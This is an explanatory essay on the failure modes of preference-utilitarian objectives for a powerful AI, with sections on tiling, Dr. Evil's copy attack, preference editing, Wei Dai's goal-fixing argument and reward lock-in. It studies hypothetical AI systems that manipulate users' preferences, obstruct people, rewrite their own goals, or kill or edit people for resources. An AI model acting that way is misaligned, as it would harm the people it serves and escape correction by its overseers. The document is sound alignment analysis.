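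### Counting only people who exist anyway

The table's last column follows the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Creating new minds adds nothing to the score, so the machine has no reason to make them or to kill anyone for resources. Its best plan is to edit both people, which replaces their desires rather than the people themselves. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes what that could mean for someone whose life is already going well. They take a pill that makes them abandon their career and loved ones but leaves them with more satisfied preferences over their lifetime.

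Applied strictly, the slogan also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, so Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it. A weaker rule gives existing people extra weight. In the example, keeping and editing one person takes 4 units (3 for upkeep and 1 for the edit), enough to make 8 small minds. The machine therefore keeps the person only if they count for more than 8 new minds. If a small mind took a tenth as many units to make, the threshold would rise to 80, so a weight that protects people today may not protect them once minds take fewer units.

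The protection also fails if someone else makes the new minds, because once they exist they have claims of their own. niplav adds that one of people's existing preferences might be for as many copies of that same preference as possible. Under the rolling version, each copy the machine made would count in its next decision and strengthen the case for making more.

### Capture by copying

People can exploit a counting rule too. Wei Dai illustrated this with a story about Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In the story, the AI will start in a week and give every human equal weight. A rival, Dr. Evil, can scan brains and run them as software, though too slowly to build a competing AI in time. He plans to make a trillion copies of himself but has storage for only a few hundred. Identical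 copies compress to little more than the size of one, so he compresses them. He first gives each copy a unique experience, in case the AI treats exact duplicates as a single person.

With n copies and N other people, the copies hold a share n/(n + N) of the total weight. Against 8 billion people, a trillion copies hold about 99.2%. Averaging doesn't help. The copies exist whatever the AI does later, so dividing by the population doesn't change how it ranks policies. The fixed version doesn't help either if the copying happens before the chosen date. Choosing a date before anyone could copy minds would exclude Dr. Evil, but also everyone born since.

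The AI could instead give less weight to minds that resemble each other. That would shrink Dr. Evil's trillion votes to about one, but it would also shrink the vote of any large group of ordinary people who think alike. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making anyone who creates duplicates share their voting power with them, so that copying adds no votes. This works if the AI can trace each copy to its original. It doesn't cover a newly designed mind that merely agrees with its maker, and it is hard to apply to "fission-fusion monsters", Schwitzgebel's term in *Strange Intelligence* for beings that can divide and merge at will.

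Payments can be exploited in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that digital minds can claim on equal terms with humans. As digital minds multiply, the payment to each recipient falls until a human can't live on it, though a digital mind still can.

### When more copies add less

The argument for tiling assumes that the score grows in proportion to the number of satisfied beings. Taking the square root of the total makes each extra being count for less, but creating more still raises the score. Twenty satisfied minds score about 4.5, while two score 1.4. Eckersley notes that any unbounded increasing function of total utility eventually leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, on which an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Adding the average to the total doesn't avoid this, because the total outweighs the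 average once the population is large enough.

Even a bounded function can rank outcomes by the number of minds, N. For example, N/(N + 1) never reaches 1 but rises with every new mind. The bound does affect choices between gambles. A machine that maximises N would give up a certain 20 minds for a 1% chance of 10,000, while one that maximises N/(N + 1) would not.

A hard cap on the score stops the growth. If the score stops rising at two satisfied beings, making a third adds nothing. But the machine can reach the cap by making two small minds using 1 unit, which leaves the original people without houses.

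A cap on each being's score stops a single giant mind, or a wish with an arbitrarily large number attached, from dominating the total, but many small minds still can. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating one mind that outweighs humans with many minds that outweigh them collectively. An objective that adds up scores treats the two cases alike, but anyone designing a cap has to deal with them separately.

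If each additional copy of a mind earned less credit, the machine would make slightly different minds instead of identical ones, much as Dr. Evil did. Suppose each design scores the square root of its number of copies. A hundred copies of one design would then score 10, fifty copies each of two designs would score about 14, and a hundred different designs would score 100.

Shulman and Bostrom's own proposal relies on humans gaining less and less from each addition to their wealth. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It may also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because even a 0.01% share of future wealth could be vast. A machine that maximised the total would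 still reject the split, since 99.99% is less than 100%. To get the split, a designer would have to add a separate term to the objective for existing people that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The machine would then leave them resources as long as another unit raised their term by more than the value of the new minds it could create. But if the term counted whatever preferences people ended up with, the machine could raise it with fewer resources by editing those preferences.

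## Is the outcome bad if everyone in it is satisfied?

Calling these outcomes "degenerate" assumes that they are bad, which a consistent preference utilitarian might deny. Suppose the machine with 10 units of resources edits the two people who wanted houses so that neither wants one anymore. Both would then say they are content, and both would refuse a second edit that restored the old wish. Nobody in that world has a complaint, so it is hard to say who the outcome is bad for.

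Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends the view that a life you don't now want can still be better for you. He imagines a billionaire offering you a Brand-New Life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop you longing for your old life. Your old life is a fine one with some disappointments, while the new one will satisfy far more of the desires you will have while living it. Heathwood would turn the offer down, but he thinks the new life would be better for him.

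Heathwood judges each life by the desires the person has in that life, and by this standard the Brand-New Life is better. He shows that judging both lives by the desires a person actually has goes wrong in ordinary cases. It implies that someone who eats the same dull dinner every night, and has no desire to try a cuisine they would love, is better off sticking with the dull dinner. Its verdict also depends on which life you choose, since the Brand-New Life would have been worse for you if you decline it and keep your old desires, but is better for you if you accept it and acquire the new ones. Heathwood adds that declining the Brand-New Life need not be irrational, because people may rationally aim at things other than their own good.

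Some changes of preference also look clearly good. In one of Zinke's cases, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, and her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Yu describes a man who strongly wants to be taller. He can't grow, so he would be better off wanting to be the height he is.

Heathwood's claim is about how good a life is for the person living it. It does not justify secretly giving a stranger the pill, because an act can benefit someone and still wrong them. An empty world has no complaints either, so a defender of the edited world has to appeal to the amount of satisfaction in it rather than the absence of complaints.

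### Rawls on attachments

The philosopher John Rawls objected to that appeal in 1982. If satisfaction is all that matters, he wrote in a passage that Zinke quotes, we must be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. Rawls called people who live this way "bare persons". A bare person would give up a marriage for a hobby if a pill could make the hobby more satisfying.

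Someone who loves their husband wants his company in particular, and would not consider an equally strong enthusiasm for gardening a fair exchange. A theory that treats the two as interchangeable is wrong about what the person wants, which is the only thing it is meant to track. A few people may say that the two are interchangeable for them, because they value satisfaction itself above any attachment. Their preference is no reason to treat everyone else the same way.

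In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry replied that Rawls had attacked only one reading of the theory. On Barry's reading, it can be good to satisfy the wants people actually have even if it isn't good to have as many satisfied wants as possible. This would let the husband stay, but it requires a reason to favour the wants that happen to exist.

### Giving Ann the apple or changing her mind

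Zinke defines radical world-directed utilitarianism as the view that only changing the world to fit people's preferences has value. Radical preference-directed utilitarianism is the view that only changing preferences to fit the world has value, so if Ann has a banana but wants an apple, we should make her prefer the banana. Zinke calls this second view a nonstarter and defends liberal preference utilitarianism, on which both methods are equally good and only total satisfaction counts. The outcome version of the objective is liberal in this sense.

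Zinke then challenges the liberal view with a "preference adjustment machine". It deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then gives them the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already true. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person will strongly prefer that it died on a Tuesday. The liberal view implies that we are obliged to connect everyone to the machine.

People could object that they have preferences about their preferences. Ann may want nobody to tamper with her wish to be a pop star. Zinke answers that the machine should remove her wish not to be tampered with before it changes her wish to be a pop star. This fails only for a preference that refers to itself, such as the wish that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one. The machine can't remove that wish without frustrating it, but it can outweigh the loss by satisfying other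 preferences.

Zinke considers a Preference Principle to keep people out of the machine. Under this principle, we should satisfy actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This gives a sensible result in the pop star case. In the example with two people and one affordable house, the machine would build the house and edit the preferences of whoever goes without. That is better than editing both people's preferences, but the second person may not want it. Zinke worries that a preference utilitarian can't justify the principle. The natural reasons for it are autonomy and a person's authorship of their own wants, and neither counts in a theory where only satisfied preferences have value.

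### Parfit's addict

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, tried to block such results from inside the theory. In his example, he offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once from the ample supplies he gives you. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life is unchanged.

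A summative theory, as Parfit calls it, adds a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative one for each unfulfilled desire, in proportion to their strength. Suppose fulfilling each morning's craving adds 10, and your standing wish to be free of the drug subtracts 3 a day. Your total then rises by 7 with each day of addiction. Parfit finds it implausible that he has done you any good by addicting you.

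Parfit counts only global preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. The morning cravings are not counted separately, because you took them into account in forming your view of the addiction. A rule that ignored every desire you would prefer not to have would absurdly imply that great pain is not bad for you, because someone in great pain has an intense desire for it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire.

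Heathwood doubts that the drug could satisfy a strong desire without giving any pleasure. If you badly want something, know that you are getting it, and still want it while you get it, you seem bound to feel some pleasure, and Parfit's own account of pleasure appears to imply this. If the drug does give pleasure, taking it resembles drinking coffee every morning, which few people consider a disaster as long as they have a steady supply. The remaining objection is that you wish not to be addicted, but Heathwood sees no reason why a weaker desire should outweigh stronger ones merely because it is global. He compares this wish to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing can leave.

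This reply is somewhat persuasive about the drug, but less so about an edit that removes a marriage or a vocation, because the person's reasons for refusing that edit are not leftover prejudice.

### Editing the global preferences too

Parfit designed the case so that you reject the addiction both before and after the injection. If the injection also changed your preferences about being addicted, you would not regret it afterward.

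Parfit imagines that you can stay at home with *King Lear* or go to a party, and that you will be glad of whichever you choose. He therefore compares how strong each preference would be. If you would be mildly glad about the party and very glad about the play, the play gives you the better evening. By that rule, an edited life would be better than the original whenever the editor made the new global preference strong enough. If Faith's pill left her far gladder to be a pilot than she would ever have been to be an astronaut, Parfit's global theory would recommend the pill.

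Other appeals to higher preferences have the same weakness. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that addicts' wishes not to crave the drug should override, or at least compete with, the craving. It also weighs the preferences of a person's future selves against those of the present one, to explain why a moment's relief doesn't justify a risk of HIV. A machine that can decide what the future selves will want can therefore use their preferences to override the present self's. Yu's hidden desires, such as the desire not to have one's psychology changed artificially, count against an edit, but they don't rule it out if the edit removes them and puts enough satisfaction in their place.

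We can condemn even a complete edit by using a standard that the edit can't change. Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated. He also describes a composite view, on which the good life consists in having things like knowledge and mutual love and strongly wanting them. A person who loved nobody and wanted only what was already the case would fall short on this view, because their desires would be satisfied but they would lack mutual love.

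Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, proposes a smaller departure. His machine makes people want everything that actually happens, which leaves them with no motivation to change anything. Forrester argues that desires can be more or less fitting, much as fear is fitting only if its object could harm you, and that satisfying a desire adds more to well-being the more fitting the desire is. So if the machine makes someone want every injustice in the world to occur, satisfying that desire adds little or nothing to their well-being. What is fitting can vary with the creature, so dog food, for example, is a fitting thing for a dog to want.

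These standards remove much of the theory's original appeal, which was that it let people decide what was good for them. Parfit recalls a man Rawls imagined, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on lawns when he could do useful mathematics. He may be wasting his life according to an objective list, and a machine working from that list would have a reason to edit him. An earlier draft of *The Desire Machine* mentions the other option, which is to explain the intuition away and accept that the machine is good for people.

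### Favouring the preferences that exist

The ethics writer Michael St. Jules develops Barry's idea in what he calls preference-affecting views, which are in favour of making preferences satisfied but neutral about making satisfied preferences. The wording adapts Narveson's slogan about making people happy, applying it to each preference separately. If we edit Ann to want her banana, the frustration of her original wish for the apple counts as a loss, and satisfying the new wish doesn't make up for it. This holds even if we change her preferences at every level, including her global preferences.

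This gives the result Rawls wanted, and it explains why an edit that everyone later endorses can still be bad for the person who underwent it. It also has several drawbacks.

*The Desire Machine* argues against judging changes only by the desires a person has beforehand. By that standard, losing a desire usually looks like a mistake, because you will stop working for what you now want. It would imply that we should never have given up the desires we had as children. A view that counted only the preferences existing today would share this problem. A view that counted only the preferences that will exist whatever we do would ignore most of what people want in the far future, since our choices affect who lives then and what they care about. St. Jules rejects both restrictions. He wants to give weight to preferences that depend on our choices without treating their creation as a gain, but it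 is difficult to specify precisely how to do that.

Once the edit has made Ann want the banana, giving it to her surely does her good. A neighbour who learns of tomorrow's edit and buys her a banana today also does her good. The new desire seems to count for the neighbour but not for the editor. One could adopt the rule that a desire doesn't count for an agent who is deciding whether it will exist. But then how well Ann's life goes depends on which agent is judging it, which is odd.

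Neutrality also seems to undervalue ordinary kindness. Taking a friend to their first concert may give them a passion they keep for decades, and most people would call that a benefit in itself. St. Jules replies that the friend was probably disposed to enjoy music all along, so the concert only uncovered an existing attitude. This reply covers many cases, but it doesn't easily explain what a newborn loses by dying, since a newborn has hardly any wishes about the years ahead. St. Jules also expects such views to give less priority to preventing human extinction, because they don't count the satisfactions of people who might never exist as a benefit.

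A compromise would count new satisfactions but require them to outweigh the losses by some margin. This might restrain a well-meaning doctor, but an optimiser that can make new desires arbitrarily strong will exceed any finite margin.

### Wants that fit the circumstances

Even without a machine's help, people adjust their wants to what they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox's change of mind, which he doesn't choose, from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. He asks why satisfying people's wants should settle what is just if a lack of options produced those wants.

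In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their condition and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Under an objective that scored satisfaction, there would have been little to improve. Nussbaum instead proposes a list of capabilities, such as bodily health, that everyone should have whether or not they have learned to ask for them.

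Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that adaptation is often reasonable, and that an adapted preference can give a person good reason to act if they would endorse it on reflection. Zinke cites Bruckner to support the idea that the would-be pop star should adjust her own ambitions. In a similar case from Yu, someone with no musical talent wants to be a violinist and would struggle to make a living, but could come to want a career in engineering and do well at it. Such adjustments are a large part of growing older, so it would be a mistake to treat every one as a defect.

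We also can't ignore the preferences that hardship produces. If a poor woman has come to want only a better stove, and we discount the wish because poverty shaped it, we lose a reason to give her the stove.

These tests are less reliable when a powerful editor shapes preferences than when poverty does. Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, and a competent editor could make sure that they would, unless the endorsement has to come from the person as they were before the edit. Elster's concern with how a preference arose is a reason to object to an edit made without the person's knowledge, but not obviously to a pill taken deliberately. Nussbaum's list gives grounds to reject an edit that leaves people hungry and content, but no grounds to object to the contentment if they are also well fed.

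### Which views condemn what

Editing someone and creating someone are separate acts, and a view can object to one and allow the other.

| View | Does it condemn editing people into contentment? | Does it condemn creating contented minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal preference utilitarianism | No | No |
| Counting only people who exist anyway | No | No, but it gives no credit for them |
| Parfit's global preferences | Only if people still object afterwards, or would have been gladder without the edit | No, it compares lives for one person |
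| Objective lists and fitting desires | Yes, if people lose real goods or come to want worthless things | No, but trivial wishes earn little |
| Preference-affecting views | Yes, if it goes against preferences people already have | Only if existing preferences suffer for it |
| Elster's test of how a preference arose | Yes, if it happens without the person's choice | No, a new mind has no earlier wants to adapt |

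The verdicts on creation assume that the view has no further rule about which beings to make. Preference-affecting views give us a reason to object when the machine uses the two people's house to make 20 small minds, or kills the two people for their resources while they want to live. They give us no reason to object when it makes twenty million small minds from matter that nobody wanted. To object to that, we have to think the matter should have gone to beings with better lives, who had friends and things to find out. An objective list supports that claim if we add up the goods across everyone, but the same sum would favour replacing us with beings who had deeper friendships than ours and knew more.

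## Does counting only the preferences people have now solve the problem?

The rolling version of the objective removes the reward for creating new preferences. But in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai argued that a machine with this objective would change it to the fixed version. The preferences of the people alive on one arbitrary date would then shape the whole future.

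Some readers thought U less dangerous than Wei Dai did. Hal Finney expected strong limits on how far a machine could persuade people to like the world as it is. Wei Dai replied that the machine would modify people physically instead. He also described a machine that isn't clever enough to persuade people, so it builds a cleverer one to advise it. The adviser makes the first machine perfectly satisfied with the way things are, both shut down, and humanity carries on as before. Wei Dai took this as a sign that U is not reflectively consistent, meaning a machine able to rewrite its own goals wouldn't keep U.

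### Why the machine would fix the date

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed something close to U′ in a comment on the post. His machine would judge each decision by people's current utility functions and ignore any change in those functions. For example, it would decide whether to industrialise an isolated tribe by what the tribe wants now. If it went ahead, it would base its later decisions on what the industrialised tribe wanted. A commenter called arbimote pointed out that the machine might freeze a dying patient to save their life, leaving them with no current preferences. At the next decision, the objective would favour thawing the patient only if somebody else wanted it.

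A larger difficulty appears when the machine has to plan ahead. Suppose three people live in a town with one free plot, and all three want it to have a library, even after they die. The machine can't build anything for thirty years. By then, two of the three will have died, and four people will have been born who want a racetrack instead.

Today the rolling version gives the library three points and the racetrack none. In thirty years it will give the library one point and the racetrack four, so the machine will build the racetrack. By today's count, the machine does better if it rewrites its goal now so that only today's three residents ever count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem, in which each choice in a series can seem to suit a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly.

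The same result holds beyond the town example. Let U₀ be the machine's goal today. If all its later decisions follow U₀, it can still reach any history that it could have reached by letting its goal change, and it picks the one that U₀ ranks highest. Fixing the goal therefore never scores worse under U₀ than letting it change, and it scores better whenever the later goals would lead to a history that U₀ ranks lower. This assumes that the act of fixing the goal doesn't lower the score. It could lower the score a great deal if people alive today hate the idea, because their objection counts under U₀.

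A machine that can't rewrite its goal could get the library by raising the newcomers to want one, or by preventing their births. The rolling version doesn't reward a machine for creating contented people, but it can still reward it for influencing newcomers, because their wants will affect its later decisions.

Justin Shovelain raised the self-modification problem with Armstrong, who conceded that his rule didn't work as he had hoped. An earlier version, for a machine that answers a single question, had worked reasonably well, presumably because a machine that decides only once has no later decisions to control.

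### What "current utility function" means

Mitchell Porter objected that only a badly programmed machine would fix the date whose preferences it counts. The machine's goal is a function that varies with time. If it applies today's values to all times, it has adopted a different function, which can give the same future a different score. Porter said in the discussion of the post that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

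On one reading, the machine's current goal is to satisfy today's preferences throughout the future, so it rewrites itself to keep using them. On the other reading, its goal is to follow the whole rule, which judges each moment by the preferences people have at that moment. That goal allows the machine to build a racetrack for the people who will live beside it, and gives it no reason to rewrite itself.

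Porter's reading resolves the inconsistency, but it also brings back the incentive that U′ had removed. It judges each moment by the preferences held at that moment and sums the results, which is the real-time objective. Under that objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increased the total.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a machine that avoids both results. At each step it reads the person's current state of mind θₜ, plans H steps ahead as if R_θₜ would judge them all, takes the first action and then plans again. It expects to carry out its present plan, so it sees nothing to gain by fixing its goal or by controlling what people will want later. The drawback is that it is wrong about its own future. It may spend years laying the foundations of a library and then dig them up for a racetrack. (Researchers have proposed the same device for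 a machine's own reward function.)

Wei Dai's last step therefore works only if the machine can rewrite itself, foresees that its goal will change, and judges that change by its current goal. Designers could try to leave out one of these features, but foresight would be hard to leave out of a very capable planner, because the planner has to predict its own later actions.

### Keeping Bob as he is

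Wei Dai's functions specify which people count, but those people can change their minds. The commenter LauraABJ thought this was a far worse problem than the difference between generations, citing a friend who, while addicted to heroin, hadn't cared about wasting away as long as there was more of the drug. A fully fixed objective has to specify both whose preferences count and the time at which they hold them.

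For one person, this gives what Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

This objective differs from the real-time objective only in that it evaluates every step using θ₀, the person's state of mind at the start. A company could end up with this objective by learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations. If the user of a therapy chatbot began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

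The best policy is to leave Bob alone if he starts with his original outlook, but to show him conspiracy content at every step if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he then returns to his old outlook by chance and wants the content to stop, the machine will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because the objective gives his new opinion no weight. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that a system unnaturally keeps a person with a particular reward function. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", in which advanced AI freezes the values of a whole society, an outcome U″ could also produce.

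Asking Bob again from time to time what he wants may not free him, because as long as the content keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more of it.

A robot can also lock in a person's current preferences by obstructing her. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a human playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which players put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. The human cares about the team's score and, at first, enjoys only delivering soups. Doing a task makes her enjoy it more, and a single onion is enough to make her like both tasks equally. While crossing the kitchen, she could easily carry an onion back to a pot, which would help the score. But she would then want to spend more time on onions, and enjoying that has no value under her original preferences. A robot that maximises reward as defined by those preferences may therefore block her way to the pot.

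### The writer's curse

If only the preferences people have now count, an AI system can't gain by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can sometimes still gain by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the writer's curse, a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would grow averse to the life.

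The initial-reward objective scores every step by the ambitious Derek's preferences, which rate being a poet highly. The assistant therefore urges him into poetry and keeps him there. The Derek he becomes scores each step at −10, but the best policy would be the same if he scored each step at −1,000. So an objective that serves a person's original preferences can produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the preferences the person ends up with.

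The assistant gains nothing from Derek's aversion, which is a side effect of the life he wanted. In another case from Carroll and colleagues, the assistant has to change a person's preferences to get him what he originally wanted. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. To get him to drink two, the assistant has to make him aim for three, which it can do by making him anxious about dehydration. The result scores 0 by his original standard, because he drinks exactly the right amount, but −5 by his new one, because he falls short and worries about it. Carroll and colleagues admit that the case is somewhat implausible, but many real goals share its structure, since people often have to change to get what they want.

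Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy, and people do choose ambition over happiness, so one could defend the assistant in his case. But expecting to be unhappy as a poet is different from expecting to stop wanting to be one. Many people who would accept the unhappiness would want a way out if they stopped wanting to be poets.

A machine that rereads people's preferences at each step gives them that way out. The table compares this machine with one that follows the initial-reward objective, and adds the example of a reader who prefers clickbait until it destroys their trust.

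| Person at the start | Preferences read once | Preferences read at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, already a conspiracy theorist | Shows him conspiracy content for ever | Shows it for as long as he wants it |
| Derek, ambitious | Urges him to be a poet for ever | Urges him until he is averse, then stops |
| A trusting reader | Shows clickbait for ever | Shows clickbait, then news once the reader is disillusioned |

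Rereading Derek's current preferences lets him give up poetry, but only after the assistant has pushed him into it. If leaving him alone revives his ambition, the assistant will start urging him again. Rereading Bob's preferences does little for him unless something else changes his mind first.

### A wish for more copies of itself

A present preference can also bring back tiling. niplav describes a preference, P, for as many physical copies of itself as possible, and fears a universe filled with systems that implement P. Although P refers to itself, someone could specify it in much the same way that programmers write a quine, a program that prints its own code.

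The weight P would need depends on whether new copies count. Suppose a machine has a million units of resources and serves a hundred people. Each person wants a house, which takes 6 units to build and is worth one point. One of them also holds P, and gains a billionth of a point for every copy, which takes half a unit to make. The machine builds the hundred houses first, because they earn far more per unit. That leaves 999,400 units. If nobody wants them for anything else, the machine uses them to make almost two million copies, for a total gain of about 0.002 points.

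So under the fixed version, a preference with even a tiny weight is enough to determine how the machine uses whatever nobody else wants, but it is also easy to outweigh. If each copy bothered each of the other 99 people by a ten-billionth of a point, their combined objections would be nearly ten times the copy's value, and the machine would make no copies. In a universe where most matter is of no use to anyone now alive, the outcome may depend on such faint preferences.

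The rolling version is more dangerous because every copy is a new holder of P. With m holders, the next copy is worth m billionths of a point. Once m passes about 83 million, a unit spent on copies earns more points than a unit spent on houses, so people born after that don't get houses. If the machine had a million units to spend at each decision, it would pass that threshold after about 42 decisions. Mild objections would still stop the machine from making copies at the start, when there is one holder. But if someone else made nine more copies, the ten holders would outweigh the 99 objectors, and the machine would start making copies itself.

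Perhaps nobody has exactly this preference. A believer who wants as many people as possible to share the faith, including the wish to convert others, comes fairly close.

### What present people want for the future

Several commenters saw nothing wrong with U″. Wedrifid observed that many people alive now have altruistic preferences, which can extend to later generations, and thought U″ was at least coherent enough to implement without an absurd result. Kutta argued that present preferences already contain everything worth counting. On this view, people care about their future selves, people not yet born and animals, and a machine can't satisfy people by changing what they want if they don't want it to. Adding a concern that no living person has would be as arbitrary as adopting the goal of a machine that makes paperclips.

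This answers much of Wei Dai's worry. The town's three residents may care more about pleasing the newcomers than about having a library, in which case U″ would favour the racetrack. Similarly, if parents want their children to decide for themselves how to live, the machine has a reason to take the children's preferences into account.

But the children's wishes would count only to the extent that their parents cared about them. Many Europeans in 1650 wanted the authorities to punish heretics, and a machine that counted only the preferences people had that year would still give that wish full weight today. Some of the same people also wanted to do whatever was truly right. Whether that more general wish would outweigh the wish to punish heretics depends on how strongly they held it and how the machine interpreted it.

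Moral growth raises a similar difficulty. niplav argues that any stable preference implies a further preference for keeping it, since people who stop wanting something usually stop working for it. An agent that serves only existing preferences would then have to stabilise them, although we want people to be able to reflect and improve. niplav doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, because human preferences are probably never that consistent. Many people also want to improve, and a fixed objective can include that preference like any other.

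Suppose a student's strongest preference today is that the machine should satisfy whatever she wants in ten years. An objective based on her current preferences would then give the machine an incentive to change what she wants, because it could make her future preferences easier to satisfy. To prevent this, she would have to add that any change must come from her own reflection, and specify which teachers, books and arguments may contribute to it. Counting only current preferences therefore allows for growth only to the extent that people can describe today what kind of growth they would accept.

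Armstrong later argued that we may not need such precision. He imagined a machine that maximises

qF + (1 − q)V

where F measures how far your preferences are fulfilled, V measures your pleasure, and q is a number between 0 and 1. With a low q, you would generally be happy, and the machine would follow your preferences if they didn't make you unhappy. With a high q, it would fulfil any preference that didn't cause you great misery. These futures differ enormously, but Armstrong considered all of them adequate, and thought that few of us would risk the survival of the universe to move q within the middle range. The danger lies at the ends. Near 0 your preferences hardly matter, and near 1 you might be miserable for ever while getting everything you chose, as can happen in some forms of depression.

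A critic asked why a q of 5% wasn't already too close to 0. If moving from 100% to 5% halved F, and F were the right measure of value, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything. Armstrong replied that no single measure is the right one, because people's preferences are partly undefined and contradict each other. He said it was important for each preference to get some real weight.

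The critic has a point about the ends of the range. Suppose a good ordinary life scores 90 for F and 80 for V, while permanent stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, against the person's wishes, scores 0 and 100. With q at 50%, the ordinary life scores 85 overall and the stimulation scores 50. With q at 5%, the ordinary life scores 80.5 and the stimulation scores 95. The two are equal when q is about 18%, though this threshold would change if we measured pleasure on a different scale. As Armstrong himself mentions, the conflict disappears if a harmless pill can make people happy while they pursue everything else they want.

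The mixture also starts from a function F that already expresses a person's preferences. Whatever the value of q, somebody would still have to decide whether Derek's F represents his ambition or his aversion.

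## Why is it hard to say whose preferences count and what they are?

Every version of the objective needs a list of the beings whose preferences count and, for each of them, a function that represents what they want. The examples so far stipulated both, with two people who each wanted a house. A real machine would have to find the people and their wants in a physical world where neither is labeled. niplav distinguishes the identification problem, which is to find which physical structures have preferences, from the location problem, which is to find where in those structures the preferences are. Solving one doesn't solve the other, since we can be certain that a stranger wants things without knowing what they want.

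### Stones, thermostats and missed trains

An obvious way to identify a system's preferences is to watch what it does and ask what it seems to be trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We treat the system as if it had beliefs and goals, and see whether that helps us predict it. This works well for animals, but it also fits a stone that rolls downhill and stops at the bottom. If behaviour is the only evidence, the stone wanted to be there and its preference is now satisfied. niplav points out that any system in equilibrium seems to have got what it wants.

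*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. We can say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees and that it always succeeds. We can equally say that it has no goal, because a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that if we know how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and its responses involve no chance, then some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the single best choice. For example, we could credit the system with believing that it would lose all hope of success if it ever acted differently. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an explanation is rarely if ever fruitful, but we supply the standard of fruitfulness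 ourselves; it doesn't come from the behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) propose calculating the probability that a system is an agent, which optimises something, rather than a device, which only turns inputs into outputs. Their calculation uses Bayes' rule, so it needs a starting probability for each, and the behaviour doesn't supply those either.

A behavioural test can also miss preferences that exist. A completely paralysed person may move no more than the stone does.

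If a machine assumes that people who can act always choose perfectly, it will infer that they are doing exactly what they most want at each moment, and it won't find any unfulfilled preferences. It will infer that someone who runs for a train and misses it wanted a short run. To infer that the runner wanted to catch the train, the machine has to assume that people sometimes try to do things and fail.

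### Preferences in a world of cells

Economists usually start with a given set of agents and their utility functions. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries not to assume either. His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a few states. A rule determines the next state of the whole collection from its present state. Agents don't appear in the rule. Oesterheld asks what preferences every structure, meaning any pattern on a finite set of cells, might have at each time step.

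The answer is a probability for each possible utility function u. Since the world contains only cells, there is no hidden intention to discover. Oesterheld therefore imagines that somebody chose the structure in order to maximise u, and uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from the structure to the goal:

P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

Here P(str | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure, and P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before considering the structure. The structure's welfare is the sum of P(u | str) × u(h) over all utility functions u, where h is the whole history of the world. The world's total welfare is the sum of this quantity over every structure at every time step.

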